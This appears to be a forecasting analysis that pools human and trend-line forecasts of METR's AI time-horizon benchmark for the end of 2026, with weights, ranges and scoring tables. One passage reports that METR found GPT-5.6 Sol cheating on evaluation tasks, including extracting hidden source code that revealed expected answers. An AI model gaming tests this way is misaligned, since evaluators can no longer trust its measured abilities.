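From 20 April to 31 December is 8.4 months. METR's original paper found a doubling time of seven months, while Kokotajlo had put the current one at four months in the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues. These rates give very different forecasts:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

Lifland's estimate in the same update was 4.5 months, which gives 5.5 hours.

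The seven-month figure describes the horizon at 50% success. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, but it's worth checking, since an error in the doubling time goes straight into the forecast. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, recorded an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and a previous best of 20 minutes, which OpenAI's o3 shared with Claude 4 Opus. METR's estimate for the original GPT-4, on its newer tasks, was 37 seconds. The table shows how fast the horizon must have doubled to get from each of these to 1.5 hours by 20 April 2026:

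| Starting point | 80% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, new tasks | 37 seconds | 5.2 months |
| o3, April 2025, old tasks | 20 minutes | 5.6 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025, old tasks | 25 minutes | 4.6 months |
| GPT-5, raised by 55% to allow for the new tasks | 39 minutes | 7.0 months |

The last row assumes that the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by as much as they raised its 50% horizon. The record supports seven months with that adjustment and closer to four without it. The GPT-4 row uses the same tasks at both ends and falls in between, but its three-year window could hide a recent speed-up in growth.

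Neither rate can be ruled out for the 80% measure, so a reasonable central estimate weights them equally. Averaging 3.4 and 6.4 hours on a logarithmic scale gives 4.7 hours, which corresponds to doubling every 5.1 months.

A faster trend is harder to justify. One commenter replying to tdo read AI 2027's graph as forecasting four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach that by then. In April 2026 the record was still 1.5 hours.

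### What the human medians add

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 7.1 months, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies 6.9 months. Both match METR's long-run trend almost exactly. The public's 3 hours implies 8.4 months.

Many panellists may have just extended the best-known trend line. If so, their medians add little to it, and the close agreement between experts and superforecasters is not evidence that either group is right. But they may instead have looked at the faster recent growth and decided that it wouldn't last, in which case their forecasts add a judgment to the trend line. The medians would be the same in both cases, so the best way to find out would be to read the panellists' written explanations.

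### Weights and the pooled forecast

This pool has no AI forecast, so the suggested weights for a benchmark question are rescaled to 24% for superforecasters, 29% for experts and 47% for the trend line. The public gets no weight because the educated members of the public in the 2022 tournament were far less accurate than the other participants.

LEAP's summary gives medians for this question and not full probability curves, so the medians are what can be averaged. Time horizons grow by doubling, which makes a forecast of 3 hours as far from 6 as it is from 1.5. The average should therefore use logarithms:

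ln *H* = 0.24 × ln 3.5 + 0.29 × ln 3.4 + 0.47 × ln 4.7 = 1.38

*H* = e^1.38 = 4.0 hours

This is the pooled forecast as of 20 April. The next table repeats the calculation with other weights and with each doubling time. The weights are in the order superforecasters, experts, trend line:

| Weights | Seven-month line | Central line | Four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested (24%, 29%, 47%) | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.6 hours |
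| Equal (a third each) | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Expert-heavy (15%, 70%, 15%) | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Trend-heavy (15%, 15%, 70%) | 3.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours |

With the seven-month line, all three sources agree, so the forecast is 3.4 hours whatever the weights. With the suggested weights, switching from the seven-month line to the four-month line raises the forecast by 1.2 hours. Switching from expert-heavy to trend-heavy weights on the central line raises it by only 0.7 hours. Time spent estimating the current doubling time would therefore have been more useful here than the same time spent comparing experts with superforecasters.

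The table also understates how much weight the seven-month line gets. If the human medians are copies of that line, the suggested weights give it 76% of the pool (the humans' 53% plus half of the trend's 47%). Treating the humans and the seven-month line as one source, and giving the four-month line equal weight, raises the forecast to 4.7 hours.

### A range for the forecast

Averaging medians doesn't measure uncertainty, so the range needs another source. One guide is Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon, which had a median of 24 hours, with 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. If uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that spread implies an 80% range extending a factor of about 2.1 either side of the median. Applying that factor to 4.0 hours gives a range of 1.9 to 8.4 hours.

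Cotra was forecasting almost a year ahead, so the factor may be a little large for 8.4 months. But human ranges for AI benchmarks have usually been too narrow, and by March Cotra considered this forecast much too low, so keeping the wider range seems safer. Disagreement between the sources barely widens the range, since averaging full curves with this spread would raise the factor only from 2.1 to 2.2.

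### Updating on the measurement of 8 May

Both trend lines implied about 1.6 hours for 8 May. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was nearly twice as long and already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

A forecaster can use this result in two simple ways. The first is to treat the jump as permanent and restart the forecast from 3.1 hours. The April pool implied doubling about every six months, and with 7.8 months left, the same rate gives 7.7 hours. The second is to treat Mythos as a lucky result above an unchanged trend, which leaves the forecast at 4.0 hours and changes it only by ruling out values below 3.1.

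The truth is probably in between. A record is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate the underlying level, but a doubling is too large to dismiss as noise. If we keep half the jump on a logarithmic scale, the level on 8 May is 2.2 hours and the forecast for the end of the year is 5.5 hours. Half is a judgment call, and other fractions would give forecasts between 4.0 and 7.7 hours.

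The top of the range rises to about 12 hours. The bottom is 3.1 hours, because the record can't fall unless METR corrects it. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that the record stays at 3.1 hours.

The same measurement also changes the check on doubling times. Extending the two GPT-5 rows to 8 May shortens them from 4.6 months to 3.1 and from 7.0 months to 4.0. Someone doing the calculation in mid-May would have found the four-month line much more convincing than someone doing it three weeks earlier. The large influence of a single model is another reason to keep only part of the jump.

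### What METR could measure after May

In August, METR's log of time horizons still ended with the 8 May entry, although AI had kept improving. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities with those tasks, but considered it roughly on trend.

Later that month, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The two estimates of its 50% horizon mentioned earlier were 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave a third estimate, 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates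 robust.

METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. Neither assessment gives a number that could resolve the question.

METR then released an updated version of its time horizon plot on 20 November, with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America. New tasks make it possible to measure better models, but they also change what the forecasters were predicting. A change of method could also shift the estimates without any new model. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise Mythos Preview's from 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6,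 above every group's median. METR (2026) also reports that many reasonable changes to its statistical model would raise its 80% estimates while lowering recent 50% ones.

A question like this should specify in advance which set of tasks counts, how to treat cheating, and what happens if METR has no figure it trusts. It could also ask for the probability that the horizon is above some threshold, such as eight hours, because tests that are too easy to measure how good a model is may still show that it has passed a given level. The April pool gives a 12% chance of passing eight hours by the end of the year, and the May update gives 26%.

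### Scoring the sources and the pools

The question stays open until 31 December 2026, so any score in early December is provisional. It also depends on which of three estimates one uses for the outcome:

- **3.1 hours**, the May record. This is the right figure if the question resolves on METR's old tasks and nothing newer counts.
- **About 6 hours**, an estimate from the press report that GPT-6 Astra and similar models could finish about a working week of human work. Suppose this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was at least eight, since it had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when no model's 80% horizon exceeded 1.5. Dividing 40 by these ratios gives 7 hours and 5 hours.
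- **26.7 hours**, which Naam derived for 1 September from a general index of AI capability. The matching figure for OpenAI's internal work is only about 12 minutes.

A suitable score for a median is the absolute error, measured here in doublings. An error of 1 means the forecast was half or twice the outcome.

| Forecast made in April | If 3.1 hours | If 6 hours | If 26.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
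| No-change rule (1.5 hours) | 1.05 | 2.00 | 4.15 |
| Public (3.0) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.15 |
| Experts (3.4) | 0.13 | 0.82 | 2.97 |
| Superforecasters (3.5) | 0.18 | 0.78 | 2.93 |
| Seven-month line (3.4) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| Four-month line (6.4) | 1.05 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
| Expert-heavy pool (3.6) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 2.90 |
| Equal-weight pool (3.8) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.80 |
| Suggested pool (4.0) | 0.36 | 0.59 | 2.74 |
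| Trend-heavy pool (4.3) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 2.64 |

If the question resolves at 3.1 hours, the public's forecast is the most accurate, and the four-month line is as far off as the no-change rule. If it resolves at 6 hours or more, the four-month line is the most accurate, and the public's forecast is worse than all the others except the no-change rule. Experts and superforecasters score nearly the same in every column, so this question provides almost no evidence about which group is more accurate.

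If the question resolves at 3.1 hours only because METR couldn't measure anything higher, the weights should not change, because updating on that result would reward low forecasts for a shortage of hard tasks. The evidence about newer models points to a true figure well above 3.1 hours, so some movement toward the trend line is reasonable, but one uncertain result should not count for much. With the shrinkage formula and *k* = 20, a single question gets a weight of 1/21, or about 5%. Even if the result suggested giving the trend line all the weight, its share should rise by only 5% of the distance from 47% to 100%, or between two and three points.

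The revised weights are therefore 22% for superforecasters, 28% for experts and 50% for the trend line. Within the trend line's share, the weight on the four-month rate can rise from 50% to 60%, which is about what Bayes' rule gives for an outcome of 6 hours with the same spread as before around each line. Both changes together would have raised the April forecast from 4.0 hours to 4.2. The forecast would then have been slightly better for an outcome of 6 hours and slightly worse for one of 3.1.

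### Checking against the eight-hour forecasts

The same survey's dates for eight-hour tasks at 80% success offer a second check. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the seven-month line reaches eight hours in September 2027 and the four-month line in February 2027.

The groups' own median dates are later, and they fit badly with the same groups' forecasts for the end of 2026. The last column shows how slowly the horizon would have to double after that for both medians to be right, taking the middle of each year as the date:

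| | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 | 89 months |

Experts apparently expected the horizon to double about every seven months until the end of the year and then about every three years. A forecaster could believe this, for instance if they expect AI companies to run short of computing power. But someone who gives the seven-month trend a 60% chance of continuing should have a median of early 2028 at the latest. Someone with a median of 2030 must think that a sharp slowdown is more likely than not and that it will start soon.

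A simpler explanation is that many people worked out the 2026 figure from the trend and guessed the year for the eight-hour mark. They may also have read the eight-hour question as asking when AI will reliably do a day's work, while the 2026 question asked about the record on a benchmark. Showing panellists the doubling time that their answers imply, and letting them revise either answer, would help to separate these explanations.

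This question distinguishes the groups much better than the forecast for 2026 did. If the updated pooled estimate of 5.5 hours doubles every six months, it will reach eight hours in spring 2027. If METR confirms that timing on tasks it trusts, the superforecasters' median will have been about a year too late, the experts' about three years and the public's about ten. Experts would then deserve somewhat less weight than superforecasters on time horizons, although the suggested weights initially give them slightly more.

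### A template for reporting a pooled forecast

A pooled forecast is easier to check and score fairly if its author writes down the following before the outcome is known. The right-hand column shows the entries for the April forecast.

| Item | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Question | Highest 80% time horizon that METR has published by 31 December 2026 |
| Resolution rule | Task set in use in April 2026; cheating counts as failure |
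| If there is no reliable figure | Leave the question unscored and don't change the weights |
| Forecast date | 20 April 2026, with no later information |
| Inputs | Superforecasters 3.5 hours; experts 3.4; trend line 4.7 (from doubling times of seven and four months) |
| Weights | 24%, 29% and 47%, pooled on a logarithmic scale |
| Reasons | Frequent measurements favour the trend line; the human medians may be copies of its slower version |
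| Forecast | 4.0 hours, with an 80% range from 1.9 to 8.4 |
| Sensitivity | 3.6 to 4.3 hours across the other weights tried; 3.4 to 4.6 across doubling times |
| What would change it | A measurement well away from the 1.6 hours that both lines imply for early May |
| Scoring | Absolute error in doublings, in January 2027 |
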